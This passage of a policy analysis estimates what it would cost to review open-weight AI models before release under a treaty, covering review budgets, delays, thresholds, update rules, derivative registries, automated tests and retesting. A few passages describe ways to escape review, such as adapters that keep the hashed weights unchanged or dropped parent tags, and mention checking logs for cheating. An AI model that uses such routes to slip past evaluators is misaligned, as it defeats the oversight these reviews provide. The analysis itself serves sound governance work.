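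CAISI has far less money than its British counterpart. The American think tank IFP put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, has said it probably needs close to $100 million a year. FedScoop also reported that he proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need.

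Cheaper tests would let the same budget cover more models, but they could also pass more models that should fail. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute warned that testers who spend little on computing may underestimate a model's hacking ability, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). OpenAI assumed an attacker would have $1 million for computing when it tested gpt-oss. If a review body spent that much on each of 28 model families, it would spend $28 million a year, nearly twice CAISI's whole budget.

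A body about the size of the British institute could probably review the original families, if it did little else. It could also handle updates if most of them needed days of testing instead of weeks. If every update needed a full review by ten people, the 11 reviews under way at any time would occupy all the institute's technical staff. No plausible body could review modified copies one by one, because it would be reviewing more than 5,000 Qwen derivatives at any time, as well as derivatives of other developers' models.

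### What a month of delay costs

The UK AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months between open and closed models in hacking. A 30-day review equals 14% to 25% of that gap, and a 90-day review equals 42% to 74%. The 99 days that Tiny Aya would have spent in the queue equal 46% to 81%.

A review delay matters commercially because an open-weight model competes with closed models that are more capable but usually cost more to use. If only open-weight models wait a month for review, a four-month lag behind closed models becomes a five-month lag, and some customers will decide that the cheaper model is too far behind. The lag stays the same if closed models wait equally long, as they might under an arrangement like the American review window.

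Open-weight developers also compete with one another, and the lead among them changes faster. Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 in CAISI's exploit tests, had public weights by 2 August, so GLM-5.2 led for seven weeks at most. If Z.ai alone had waited 30 days to release GLM-5.2, it would have lost most of that time in the lead. The previous summer, Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July. If it alone had waited a month, it would have launched after all six of the late-July Qwen releases and Z.ai's GLM-4.5.

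If every developer waited the same time for review, the order of launches would not change. Unequal delays would do more commercial harm, which is a good argument for a fixed review period even when some reviews could finish sooner.

Releasing first doesn't always determine which model people use. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma each remained the base for about a tenth of new derivative models between May 2025 and March 2026, although both families had few new releases. Developers with an established following could probably tolerate a month's delay better than newcomers.

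Supporters of review see the days it takes as time to prepare, in addition to the months defenders already have before an open-weight model matches a closed one. Software companies could use those days to fix flaws found using the candidate model or a similar closed one, and hospitals could install the fixes.

A delay would help much less with flaws that become known after it ends. Holding GLM-5.3 back for a month would have protected Firefox users from the exploits it built from published fixes, but Firefox would publish more fixes the next month, when attackers would have the model. Companies would need to use the month to speed up their delivery of updates, which is harder than repairing a list of known flaws. They would also need to know that the month had begun, so the review body could not keep the candidate model entirely secret.

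Developers in states outside the treaty could publish without waiting, and no gain in the speed of review would change that.

### Choosing which models to test

The most obvious way to reduce the workload is to exempt models below some threshold. A compute threshold is easy to apply because the developer can report the figure before training. It would exempt many tiny models, including Nanbeige 4.1 3B, one of the ten that Raschka described in early 2026. But a threshold as high as the EU's would also exempt Kimi K2.5, another of the ten.

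Small specialised models would escape review too, and some are now built for security work. Cisco's Antares, for example, comes in versions with 1 billion and 0.3 billion parameters. There is no sign that either is dangerous, but someone could train an equally small model to carry out attacks.

A capability threshold fits the purpose better, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether it is above the threshold. The body could give every model a short test and fully review only those that came close to the best public models. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan (2026) sees an opportunity to develop scientific methods for matching evaluations to risk. Until such methods exist, the body would have to choose the short test largely by judgment and keep it secret from developers.

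Download counts would be a poor guide to which models to test before release. An unreleased model has no downloads, and models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, so testers who followed the counts would spend most of their time on small models. The counts might help testers decide which approved models to examine again.

### Updates and modified copies

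The body could review each family once and ask the developer to declare updates, which would get a shorter test. Suppose each of the 28 families had one full review of 30 days and four updates that took three days each:

28 × 30/365 + 111 × 3/365 ≈ 3.2 under review at once

This is less than a third of the load that full reviews of all five submissions would create. The reduction depends on the updates being small, and a model's name doesn't show whether they are. In July 2025 Alibaba released a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and, the next day, one with 480 billion that was built for programming, a skill closely related to hacking. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose name suggests a minor revision, replaced 24 of Kimi K3's 93 attention layers, the parts of a model that relate each word to the others, according to Raschka. A treaty should therefore define an update by changes in size,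 design and training compute. That definition would still miss a short burst of training on well-chosen data, so the shorter test should always include the most worrying abilities.

A registry is more realistic than testing for copies modified by other people. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* used data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models to reconstruct family trees linking fine-tuned models to their parents. An official registry could do the same with file hashes and review results. If testers later found a dangerous ability in an approved model, the review body could use the registry to find the model's descendants and ask websites to remove them.

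A registry would miss copies that people keep private or publish elsewhere. Lambert and Brand trace derivatives through a tag that names the parent model, which somebody trying to avoid attention could leave out. Even the total is uncertain, as the difference between Hugging Face's and Alibaba's counts of Qwen derivatives shows. Adapters are a further difficulty because they change how a model behaves without changing the original weights, so the hash of those weights still matches the reviewed file.

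### Faster tests and more testers

Only automated evaluation could come near to keeping up with the number of modified copies. If a standard test took one machine an hour, nine machines could handle 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. A site like Hugging Face could run the test when somebody uploads a model, since most uploaders would never contact a treaty body.

Such a test would catch a copy that openly answers dangerous questions, but would miss one that needs better tools, a longer attempt or an adapter to reveal its capabilities. The British institute warns against cheap evaluation in those cases. People would still have to check the logs of important results for cheating. For original models, automation could shorten the routine parts of a review and leave specialists more time for fine-tuning.

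Accredited national laboratories could share the work. With five laboratories, each would have about two reviews under way at a time, even if every family produced five submissions. Sharing the work would also make delays less likely when several developers submitted at once. But few countries have a suitable laboratory. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the British institute as a blueprint for other governments, many of which lack the technical knowledge to police AI.

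The laboratories would have to be independent enough for foreign developers to trust them, and CAISI shows how difficult that might be. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses CAISI's new name, says the center's job includes assessing "adversary" systems and protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. Chinese developers could reasonably object to such a reviewer, and American companies to a Chinese one. Assigning each model to two laboratories from different countries would partly address the objection but double the work.

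Accreditation would not guarantee that governments listened to the testers either. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved when the administration restricted Anthropic's models and delayed GPT-5.6, although it seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before the company took it offline. A treaty would need to tie release decisions to the laboratory's findings.

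Testing during training would shorten the developer's wait. If testers spent 20 of their 30 days on checkpoints, testing the finished model would delay its release by only ten days, or 5% to 8% of the gap between open and closed models. The body would still need as many staff, because each model would still take 30 days to test. It would probably need more, since testers would spend time on some models that developers later abandon. Tests on checkpoints would miss abilities that the developer added in the last stages of training, so testers would have to cover those in the final ten days.

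### Abilities added after review

Even if the reviewing body keeps up with releases, third parties can make a model more capable after it has passed review. The BTL-3 adapter, for example, is a small additional file that modifies Qwen, and Raschka considered its benchmark results very strong for programming and tool use. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that filtering the training data of open protein models was an effective safeguard, but that fine-tuning could sometimes overcome it. A protein model could therefore pass review because it lacked a dangerous ability, then gain that ability a month later when someone else fine-tuned it.

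Because the testers cannot anticipate all of this with their own fine-tuning, the body should retest approved models when better methods appear. With 28 new families a year, it would have about 83 on its list after three years. If it tested each for five days a year, it would be retesting one or two at any time, which is manageable. After a bad result, the body could warn defenders, ask hosting sites to stop distributing the model, and apply the new method to candidates still awaiting a decision.
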